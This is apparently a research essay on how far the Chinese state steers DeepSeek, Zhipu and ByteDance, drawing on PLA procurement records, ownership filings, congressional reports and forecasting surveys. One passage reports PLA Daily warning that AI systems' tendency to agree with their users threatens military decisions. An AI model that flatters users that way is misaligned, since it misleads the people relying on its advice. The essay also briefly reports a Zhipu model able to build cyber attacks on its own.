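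This policy describes what the leadership wants, not what any particular company has done, so it doesn't show that every Chinese AI company works for the army. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether the policy is why new companies have started to win military contracts.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and assist state intelligence work, so a company would find it hard to refuse an official request for help. But this duty applies to all organisations in China, so being subject to it is not evidence that a company supplies the military.

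Contracts can show which companies supply the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with AI, because they name a buyer, a seller and a product. For example, iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for a system to process and translate speech. These contracts are strong evidence that iFlytek Digital supplies the army, but the evidence about the better-known company iFlytek is less direct. iFlytek sold its stake in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the buyers included iFlytek executives, so the two companies probably remain close. It is just as important to establish which company did what when assessing American allegations that the model developer Zhipu helps the army.

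### What the army buys

The PLA calls its effort to build AI into its operations and strategy "intelligentization". Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe it as one of Xi's top priorities. The published contracts show a lot of activity but little spending.

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts range from language models to drones and logistics software. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of 20%, although the study reports 16%.

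In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and 243 of these were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. The table compares the 338 organisations' contracts, leaving out those with no published value.

| Type of supplier | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
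| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts (764), but state-owned enterprises won far more money. Of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. New companies have therefore entered the market without displacing the old ones. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed about their owners, and they expect that many of the new companies have indirect or hidden links to the state.

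The contracts with published values totaled $535.5 million over the two years. Tencent spent more than four times as much on AI in 2025 alone. A $170,000 contract could matter a lot to a small drone company but would hardly change the plans of a company that trains frontier models. This evidence suggests that the army buys Chinese AI but has little influence over its general direction.

The PLA's requests to suppliers show what it hopes to do. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. The PLA asked for software to help commanders make decisions and choose targets, ways to detect ships and submarines, and tools to make and detect deepfakes. One system was supposed to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three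 to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas and expected some to fail.

These documents leave out classified work, which probably includes the most advanced and expensive projects. More than a quarter of the award notices give no value, and the records for early 2023 are incomplete. The requests and awards show what units wanted and who agreed to supply it, but not whether the systems worked or whether soldiers used them. The PLA may not have published every award, so the gap between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards doesn't mean that most requests failed. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual ones, so other researchers can't easily check them.

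### DeepSeek in army tenders

DeepSeek's models began to appear in military tenders in 2025. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. Reuters counted only about a dozen tenders that year, according to Taiwan News (2025). Both counts are tiny for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found. One of the biggest winners was 100 Trust, a Shanxi company allowed to work on classified projects. Its large defence contracts were all for AI hardware, built mainly around Huawei chips. Cheung says that the PLA is turning to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports that Reuters could not confirm this but did find PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips.

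These tenders show that the army wants to use DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek works for the army. Open-weight models also make part of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a state-led project very easy to meet, because the state, like anyone else, can download the finished model. For such models, the result of the test depends almost entirely on whether the government decides when training starts and stops. Procurement records contain no sign that it does.

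### Doubts inside the army

Researchers at military institutions claim in one paper that DeepSeek uses about 40% less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class, and in another that it is about an eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough to run on a drone. Both claims are hard to check because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training energy.

Other military researchers disagree. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy think DeepSeek's R1 model is far too large for small drones. They consider V3 more suitable but worse at reasoning, and say it sometimes gives unstable or dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes have also found that DeepSeek's response times vary, its results are hard to reproduce when the network is under strain, and the tests so far have been too small to justify much confidence.

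PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, has expressed similar worries. In May 2026 it warned that personnel may lack the training to operate new weapons, including unmanned ones, and that some units had little trust in their systems, according to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026). In June it called AI's tendency to agree with its users a "severe threat" to military decisions, Liu reported in the South China Morning Post. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes that AI will make up for weaknesses in its officers' judgement. A system that agrees with a mistaken commander would instead make those weaknesses worse.

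Political control of AI could also distort military intelligence. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. The report describes it as unclear how much the PLA will use the technology or how well it will work, and points to the risk of relying on models built to fit Party ideology. For example, an analyst who asked such a model about public opinion in Taiwan might get the answer the Party prefers.

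The official position is that AI may sort data and suggest options, but a human commander must make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that PLA Daily repeats this promise whenever it discusses AI and command, but doubts that the military can keep it. Faster weapons will leave commanders less time to question a system's recommendations, even if they formally make the final decision.

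An official newspaper has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own forces, so the problems it describes are probably real. It has more reason to discuss them if the leadership wants units to fix them and use the systems more, so the published doubts don't mean that the PLA is losing interest in AI.

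## How far the state reaches into DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance

DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance are useful to compare because they had different kinds of investors. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, city governments put money into Zhipu, and foreign investors helped ByteDance grow. The state has some influence over all three, but on the public evidence none is running a state-led project, because each company's managers still decide what to train and when.

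| Form of involvement | DeepSeek | Zhipu | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Weak: the founder's main goal is AGI | Moderate: city investors want it to serve local businesses | Weak for research, strong for content |
| Funding | State-linked investors own about 5% | City funds have invested more than once | Mostly private; the state has 1% of one subsidiary |
| Supply | Mostly its own chips | Little public evidence | Mostly its own data centres |
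| Permits | Needs approval for public services | Same | Same, plus the rules for video and news apps |
| Purchases | Public bodies use its free models, often without paying it | Customers include state-owned enterprises | A small part of a consumer business |
| Commands | No known order about training | No known order about training | No known order about training; regulators closed one of its apps in 2018 |
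| State-led project? | No | No | No |

### Who owns DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng paid for DeepSeek with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and turned outside investors away until 2026. He then raised money twice in six months. Before those two rounds, he controlled about 84% of the company, according to *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, an article in the newsletter ciw.news.

DeepSeek's June round raised about 51 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself. The November round was about twice as large, probably 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion). 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場* takes this figure from The Information, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest investors, at 10 billion yuan each. Many accounts give a total of $12 billion to $15 billion because they were written before the round closed. In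 October, for example, Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) gave a minimum of 80 billion yuan and a possible total of nearly 100 billion.

BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* describes 27% of the November funding as state-owned. That money would have bought about 4.7% of DeepSeek if state-linked investors paid the same price as everyone else, because the new shares make up only about 17.4% of the company. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4 million to 19.9 million yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). State-linked investors had supplied just 2% of the money in June, so their total holding would be about 5%.

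Most of that 5% belongs to large state-owned businesses, such as China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. They have both commercial and political reasons to invest. CITIC Securities, another state-linked investor, is also preparing DeepSeek for a possible stock-market listing.

### Which state fund invested

Press reports disagreed about which government fund had bought into DeepSeek. In May, The Standard's *DeepSeek nears US$45 billion valuation as China's "Big Fund" leads investment talks* named the government's chip fund, known as the Big Fund, as the likely leader of the first round. But 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that the company registry, when it changed in July, listed a different fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, with about 0.28% of the shares. The two are easy to confuse because all of the AI fund's money came from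 the Big Fund's third phase.

The AI fund did not lead the round. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* describes a stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly in DeepSeek. The filing implied that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan. At that valuation, a 0.28% stake cost about 980 million yuan, which matches the figure Caixin reported and is less than 2% of the money raised in June.

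BGR places the AI fund's investment of about $150 million in the November round instead of June. Both dates may be right, since the fund may have invested twice. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653% of the partnership that outside investors joined in November, so the partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan. Someone must have paid the remaining 1 billion or so of the reported total directly to DeepSeek. The AI fund is the only outside investor known to hold shares directly, and it had invested almost exactly that amount in June. If it invested the same amount again in November, it now owns roughly 0.4% of the company.

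### What the state gets for its money

The AI fund's stake is tiny, but it has better terms than the other outside investors in the June round. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, those investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The AI fund has votes in DeepSeek itself and no such ban on selling.

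ciw.news concludes that any company dealing with DeepSeek is really dealing with Liang and Beijing. For Beijing, this goes too far. Liang still has about 67% of the company and runs the partnerships that hold most of the rest, so he can outvote the fund on anything, unless it has a veto that nobody has reported. The stake is probably more useful as a source of information. Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder read board resolutions and accounts, while the ordinary investors in November learned little about the company.

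Some state investors stayed out of DeepSeek's November round because they would not accept Liang's structure, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. This is good evidence that Liang had the bargaining power. If officials had been dictating terms to DeepSeek, state investors would hardly have had to choose between accepting its founder's terms and not investing. But a state-owned investor that wants a good return has much less power than the Politburo, so this doesn't show that Liang could refuse an order from China's top leaders.

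DeepSeek had links to the state long before it took outside money. China Brief notes that DeepSeek's Beijing arm helped draft a national data security standard in 2023, and that a High-Flyer affiliate had official high-tech status, which normally brings a lower tax rate. DeepSeek and High-Flyer are also both based in a heavily subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou. Such links are fairly ordinary for a successful Chinese technology company.

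If the state has tried to steer what DeepSeek works on, it has had little success. In July 2026 Liang said that the company would invest in AGI for the long term and did not aim to maximise its revenue, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek梁文鋒：將長期投入AGI，商業收益最大化非現時目標* (2026). He gave fairly low priority to AI agents for particular industries such as finance and medicine, although the government's plans promote this kind of practical use. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, so Liang seems to have chosen it himself.

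The state's power over permits may matter more as DeepSeek becomes an ordinary business. In November DeepSeek expanded its registered activities to include telecoms services that need state licences, as IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reports. A listing in Shanghai would also need regulators' approval.

### Zhipu's city backers and state customers

Zhipu (now Z.ai) has taken government money for longer. In December 2024 it raised 3 billion yuan from investors that included Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed body in Beijing. Three months later it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including a fund under a state-owned company in Hangzhou, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*.

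Zhipu promised to use the Hangzhou money to improve its models and serve businesses in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, and across the wider Yangtze delta. Companies that take a city's money typically make such commitments. Hangzhou influenced where Zhipu, a Beijing company, would look for customers, but there is no sign that it influenced how Zhipu trained its models.

State-owned enterprises are also among Zhipu's customers. They can influence its products, especially because Zhipu relies on selling to organisations and has no consumer apps on the scale of ByteDance's. But ordering a customised chatbot doesn't let them decide when Zhipu trains its next large model.

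### The dispute over Zhipu and the army

The most serious allegation against Zhipu is that it has helped to modernise China's military. The US Commerce Department made this accusation in January 2025, when it put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The listing shows what American officials believe, perhaps on the basis of good intelligence, but it doesn't let outsiders check the evidence.

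The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China returned to the subject in a joint report in November 2026. One annex covers Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the military branch responsible for cyber operations. Another covers state support for Chinese AI developers, and the two total about two pages. A classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but readers cannot judge how much weight to give it.

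The committees also point out that Zhipu's newest open-weight model is very good at cyber attacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete attacks on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. This is a good reason to worry about the model, but not evidence that Zhipu works for the army, because the army could download the model without the company's help.

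A contract, a payment or a customised version of the model would be much better evidence because it would show that Zhipu had knowingly supplied the army, although the army would still be only a customer.

### ByteDance and the 1% stake

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin, has needed the least state money of the three. ByteDance says global investors such as General Atlantic and Susquehanna own about 60% of the parent company, its founder owns about 20%, and its employees together own about 20%. It can also pay for AI research out of its advertising revenue.

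The state's best-known shareholding is a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, which held important licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. A company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator (the CAC), bought the stake in April 2021 and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. This kind of stake is called a special management share, and Weibo has one too.

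The state's stake is in a ByteDance subsidiary, not the parent company, which controls the group's money and research strategy. The stake is therefore weak evidence that the state owns ByteDance or runs its AI work.

ByteDance is more exposed through its apps. In 2018 regulators ordered it to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes, because they considered the content vulgar. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly and promised to increase the company's content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Regulators could do this even though the state owned no shares in ByteDance at the time.

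After that experience, ByteDance is likely to be careful about what its chatbot, Doubao, says. If it refused an informal request from officials, they could also retaliate against Douyin, which earns far more money than Doubao. DeepSeek has no comparable business for them to threaten. ByteDance may therefore be the easiest of the three companies to pressure, even though it depends least on state money.

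### Are open-weight models a state strategy?

The November report by the two House committees is mainly about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The committees argue that China's distribution of open-weight models is a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". If they are right, a company such as DeepSeek may be carrying out government policy even though the government owns very little of the company.

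The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and reviewed public research. These sources gave the committees good evidence about why Americans choose Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It can explain from experience why it chose them, but it has no special knowledge of why Alibaba released them.

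The committees cite official documents and Chinese researchers as evidence of China's intentions. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap technology exports with products that are hard to give up, so that foreign users depend on China. This is fairly strong evidence that the government welcomes the spread of Chinese models and that some people close to it see dependence as an advantage, but it doesn't show that companies release their models because the government wants them to.

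Developers have their own reasons to release models openly. Liang says that open release is part of DeepSeek's vision and helps it commercially, and he expects its strongest models to remain open. He would have reason to say this even if officials had encouraged open release, but the commercial argument is plausible, because a little-known Chinese company can win foreign users much more easily if those users can run its model on their own machines. ByteDance has mostly kept its leading Doubao models closed, which suggests that companies are still free to choose.

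Beijing's position has also been less settled than the committees' phrase implies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Xi encouraging open source without conditions, while the planning ministry ties it to compliance systems and a standards body drafts rules for releasing models. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. They see this as the next stage of the plan, in which China starts to profit from dependence, but officials might equally have started to worry about giving away valuable technology.

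CNAS (2026), an American research institute, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It reviewed seven Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, and concluded that widespread use of their models gives the Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This seems right, and it makes intent less important for an American company choosing a model. Intent still matters for predicting who will control Chinese AI, because a government has much less control when it benefits from companies' choices than when it makes those choices for them.

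Uren also calls the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss hidden problems in Chinese models, but Uren says this is probably true of any AI system. DoorDash, at least, told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

### State subsidy or a price war?

The committees also claim that Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses because of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. This fits Zhipu reasonably well but not ByteDance, and it has fit DeepSeek only since November. State-linked investors supplied 18.8% of the money across DeepSeek's two funding rounds, and nearly all of their contribution came in the second.

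DeepSeek also cut its prices before any state fund had bought shares in it. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, reports that it made a 75% price cut for its V4-Pro model permanent in May 2026. Lin attributes such cuts mainly to domestic competition. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of a Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. These companies were competing for Chinese business customers, so their low prices were probably not mainly a plan to make Americans dependent.

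The companies also compete for staff. DeepSeek lost one researcher to ByteDance and another to Tencent before its first funding round, and Liang has said that keeping his team together is the one interest he can't compromise on. A government running these companies as a single project would have little reason to let them bid against each other for the same people.

Lin concludes that market forces have driven China's progress in AI as much as state direction has. Local governments add to the competition. More than 30 provincial governments support their own preferred companies, and in its AI plan, Anhui justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions rather than orders from Beijing. Cities also back companies based elsewhere. Hangzhou's fund invested in Zhipu, a Beijing company that competes with Hangzhou-based DeepSeek.

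This is good evidence that Beijing does not direct the whole industry, but weaker evidence against state involvement, because provinces and cities are part of the state too. Lin also accepts that Beijing has the legal power to compel companies. Companies can compete fiercely over prices and staff and still obey the same order on a matter the leadership considers vital.

### What could change these verdicts

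Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test requires the state to control when training starts and stops and to acquire the finished model. The state can easily get the models that DeepSeek and Zhipu release, but there is no public evidence that it has a copy of ByteDance's closed models. So for all three companies, the result depends mainly on who controls training.

An unpublished rule requiring developers to get permission for large training runs would make the biggest difference to whether these companies count as state-led. The rule would count even if officials had never refused anyone, because formal authority is enough to meet that part of the test. DeepSeek and Zhipu might then already qualify, if the state could also get their best models before or without a public release. ByteDance would qualify only if it also had to hand over its models.

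A private agreement with DeepSeek could also give the national AI fund veto rights. A veto over foreign investors or a stock-market listing would give the fund influence over the business but not over training. A veto over new training runs would matter much more, even with a stake of 0.4%. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, its prospectus should reveal some of its shareholders' special rights, but it probably wouldn't mention a secret government order.

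Most of the other undisclosed facts that people worry about would not show that the state controls how these companies train their models. The reported limits on travel by DeepSeek's staff, for example, show that officials consider the company important and want to protect its knowledge. Even if the reports are all true, Liang could still be choosing every training run. A secret contract between Zhipu and the army would matter a great deal for American export policy, but Zhipu's managers would still be in charge of training unless the contract let the army stop their work.

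Outsiders might see signs of an unpublished government order, such as DeepSeek suddenly ceasing to release its strongest models, or several rivals pausing large training runs at the same time. But a company might also stop releasing models to make more money, and several might pause because they couldn't get chips. The evidence for an order would be much stronger if the companies also began to share researchers and computing power, since they now compete hard for both.

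## What surveys and forecasts say about the state's future role

No published survey seems to have asked experts how much the Chinese government will control AI development as machines approach human level, though one may exist, particularly in Chinese. The closest surveys and forecasts cover other subjects, such as the US government, nationalisation in any country, or the rules that governments will agree on. In the most careful of them, the average probability was 34% that the US government would lead the project that builds a very advanced AI system. There is no good way to turn that number into a forecast for China.

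### A workshop on the American government

The 34% comes from the workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which is also the source of the test for a state-led project. Eleven people took part in the three-hour online session. Six were professional forecasters and five were specialists in American AI policy, who between them had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two AI companies.

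The participants had to imagine that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States builds the first AI system able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold. They then estimated the probability that the government had led the project. Each person first gave an estimate and reasons alone. They next saw everyone else's answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on past American technologies and discussed their disagreements. Each person then gave a final estimate, which did not have to agree with the group's.

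The forecasters averaged 28% and the specialists 40%. Participants also estimated the probability of each of five forms a government-led project could take. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical Chinese version of each form.

| Form of project | Average probability (US) | How it might look in China |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | Alibaba, DeepSeek and a state laboratory combine their work under a ministry |
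| One company agrees to a government contract | 9% | Moonshot builds the system for a ministry |
| One government laboratory does all the work | 4% | Pengcheng Laboratory builds it |
| A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% | The state moves a half-trained DeepSeek model to a national laboratory |
| The government legally compels one company to build it | 3% | The State Council orders ByteDance to build it |

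If the government did lead, participants thought there was a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in charge rather than a civilian department.

All these figures assume that the system appears by 2035 and that an American developer builds it first. If there is a 50% chance of that happening, the 34% estimate implies a 17% chance that a project led by the US government builds the world's first such system by 2035.

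The participants were very unsure of their answers. Each gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the estimate of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%. The two participants with the lowest final estimates gave ranges of 0–35% and 1–40%, so even they thought the group's average might be about right.

Participants who started with high estimates mostly still had high ones after the discussion, and the average range widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. Anderson-Samways and Delaney take this as a sign that the question is very hard. The participants may also have disagreed about American politics in ways that a three-hour discussion could not resolve.

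With so few participants, the gap between forecasters and specialists means little. If one specialist had said 10% instead of 70%, the specialists' average would have fallen by 12 points, matching the forecasters'. The organisers also found participants partly through their own professional networks, and only 11 of the 26 people they invited took part. People who think very advanced AI could arrive by 2035 were probably more likely to accept, and they may have unusual views about how governments would react to it.

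### Why 34% is not a forecast for China

Many of the participants' reasons were about American institutions, such as Congress's reluctance to spend, presidential elections and a political preference for private companies. A China specialist would have to replace nearly all of these with different reasons, and could easily reach a higher or lower estimate.

One specialist might think the odds of a state-led project are twice as high in China as in the United States, because the Party has more power over companies. Doubling the odds would raise a probability of 34%, or odds of about 1 to 2, to 51%, or about even odds. Another specialist might halve the odds, because a government that can give companies orders at any time has less need to take formal charge of a project. That would lower the probability to about 20%. Both adjustments are defensible, but the workshop provides no evidence for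 either.

The order of events might also differ. The American question was about the first such system in the world, but a Chinese developer might build one only after an American company had. The Politburo would then know what this kind of AI could do and how Washington had responded. A forecast for China in that position should depend heavily on what had happened in the United States, but the workshop's participants had no such example.

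The definition causes a more basic problem, because formal authority over training counts even if the government never uses it. In the United States, the government would probably need a contract, a law or an order to acquire this authority, so it would be fairly clear if it did. In China, some people would say the Party already has it, since the Party can in practice order any company to stop almost anything. Others would count only a specific rule or instruction about training. Two specialists could therefore expect the same events but give answers of 90% and 30%.

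The workshop's distinction between contracts and compulsion is also hard to apply to China. Under its rules, a company that signs because of government pressure still counts as a willing contractor unless the government uses a legal power to force it. That makes sense where companies regularly take the government to court. But a Chinese company might agree to a ministry's request because it feared losing its licences, and the rules would still treat the project as voluntary.

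### Online forecasts about nationalisation

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events. By the end of 2024, 69 people had taken part in its question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, and their combined forecast was a 12% chance that the group would be part of a nationalised organisation.

This question covers China only together with every other country. Suppose, for simplicity, that a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the United States builds AGI first and a 25% chance that China does. If she puts the chance of nationalisation at 6% in the United States and 30% in China, her overall answer is 12%. Another forecaster who puts it at 15% in the United States and 3% in China also gets 12%, so we can't tell from the overall answer how likely a forecaster thinks nationalisation is in China.

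Nationalisation is also narrower than state leadership, which doesn't require ownership. Only two of the workshop's five forms end with a government laboratory in sole charge, and they add up to 8%. The wording may therefore explain much of the gap between 12% and 34%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite another Metaculus forecast of a 13% chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI, and that wording sounds nearly as broad as theirs.

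A later Metaculus question, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), has a deadline of the end of 2028 and had a forecast of 20% from 82 people in November 2025. The probability is higher than in the AGI question partly because any American AI company or project counts, even one far from the frontier. The forecast therefore has little to do with who will control human-level AI, and it doesn't cover China.

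Both forecasts are also fairly old. AI and American policy changed a great deal in 2026, and Metaculus forecasters can update their answers at any time, so these numbers are more useful as a record of earlier opinion than as current estimates.

### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute and membership organisation, ran a much larger survey between April and June 2026. It asked its members, and people at partner institutes abroad, how they expected AI to affect world politics by 2035. It received 362 responses, though only 237 people completed every section. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

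More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent. The fragmented end of the scale meant that every major country runs its own competing framework. This implies some government involvement, but a national framework could be a few safety rules or a state monopoly, so respondents who expected fragmentation did not necessarily have a view on whether Beijing will run AI laboratories.

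Respondents to CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, had to suppose that a state nationalised a leading AI laboratory, or took direct control of it, within three years. More than 60% thought that this would concentrate the most advanced AI in fewer hands. They didn't have to estimate how likely it was, and the question didn't specify a country, so one person may have imagined Washington taking over OpenAI and another Beijing taking over DeepSeek.

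A different result seems to point away from state control. Three-quarters of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70% thought AI laboratories and big technology companies would gain the most among such actors. These respondents presumably don't expect governments everywhere to absorb the laboratories. But the question was about states in general, so they could think companies will become more powerful in most of the world, with China as an exception.

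A second article by Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes a deal between the United States and China as the path most likely to produce a binding agreement. The questionnaire asked respondents to assume that a binding framework had emerged by 2035 and to choose who was most likely to have driven it, so even someone who thought such a framework almost impossible had to pick an answer. More of them chose a deal between the two countries than any other answer, but this doesn't show that they expect Beijing to sign one.

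The same article says that more than 70% of respondents saw a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. But they had rated how much an accident would change governance if one happened, not how likely an accident was to cause the change.

CFR doesn't claim that its sample is representative. About 84% of those who gave their location were in North America, while 3%, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific, though not necessarily in China. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or over.

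Answers to at least one question differed clearly by age. Overall, 46% of respondents expected only a few developers to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expected dozens. But 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected a few, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Without the oldest group, about 57% would have expected a few, reversing the majority view. Answers about the Chinese state could depend just as much on who responded, especially on whether they had studied Chinese politics.

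### Forecasts of governments blocking AI releases

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have done very well in past forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's views in May and June 2026 on governments restricting AI releases. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

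China was not on the list. The question would make less sense there because a forecaster would have to decide whether the political tests that Chinese chatbots already face before launch count as safety tests. If they do, the event would already have happened many times. Otherwise, Beijing could have more control over releases than any Western government and still not meet the condition.

The 50% doesn't conflict with the workshop's 34%, although it may look like a forecast of more government control. A Western government that blocked a release would not be leading the project either.

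The exact wording soon mattered. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This major intervention didn't count because the models were already public, but a reader who knew only that forecasters were waiting for a government to restrict a release could easily have thought it did.

The panel's use of scenarios would be worth copying in a survey about China. For several questions, respondents gave separate, sometimes very different, answers for slow and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to HLMI. The median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

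The same method would show whether experts think the approach of human-level AI would itself change the Chinese state's role. A specialist might give a 30% chance of state control whether AI progress is slow or rapid, because she expects the Party to tighten its hold on all important companies anyway. Another might give 10% if progress is slow and 60% if it is rapid. A single average would not show this difference. The panel's earlier questions on security and geopolitics may be more relevant than those about releases.

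### Views inside China

The best-known evidence from Chinese respondents is about what people want. In the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, a survey of students at leading Chinese universities, 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. The students were fairly optimistic about the technology, and they ranked misaligned AI as a less likely cause of human extinction than nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change or pandemics.

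A student could support regulation because she wants fake videos labeled, and still strongly oppose the army running DeepSeek. She might also expect the state to take control of AI whether or not she wants it to. Students may be reluctant to tell a stranger that the Chinese government should stay out of something. That would make the 85.3% too high as a measure of private opinion, though there is no way to know by how much.

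The Jamestown Foundation took some of the wording of its survey from an earlier American one, which makes the two easier to compare. In the American survey, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about the effects of AI. The Chinese students were also mostly unconcerned, but less so than the Americans. The comparison is still rough, because the students are a narrow group of well-educated young people and the American survey covered the whole adult population.

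The results suggest that these students would not put up much resistance if the government wanted to regulate AI more strictly. Some of them will probably become officials or AI researchers. But they will need years to reach senior positions, and their views may change by then.

A 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers included questions about trust in the Chinese government, but the answers don't show what respondents expected the government to do. Two people could both expect Beijing to take control of AI, and one might distrust it for that reason while the other trusted it and welcomed the prospect. The survey also predates ChatGPT, DeepSeek and most of the policies that now shape Chinese AI, so it is mainly useful as a record of past opinion.

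### How far to trust expert forecasts

Even a well-designed survey about China would face the general problem that nobody has a track record on this kind of question. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of predictions a year and soon learns whether it rains on 30% of the days when she says 30%. No one has watched human-level AI arrive even once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list this lack of settled forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. (Language models did most of the drafting of their report, which RAND published, and human researchers checked and revised it.)

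Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that superforecasters do better than subject specialists at predicting events about a year away. But they found only two studies that support the accuracy of group methods like their own over much longer periods. The one study they cite of superforecasters' long-range accuracy was about things that change slowly, and a government could suddenly decide to take over an AI project.

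It is therefore unclear whom to believe when specialists and forecasters disagree. Specialists know more about how the Party works, but they may be too confident that the future will follow from the politics they have studied. Forecasters have more practice at turning opinions into probabilities, but many of them would rely on English-language news about a secretive government. A survey should report the two groups separately, as the workshop did.

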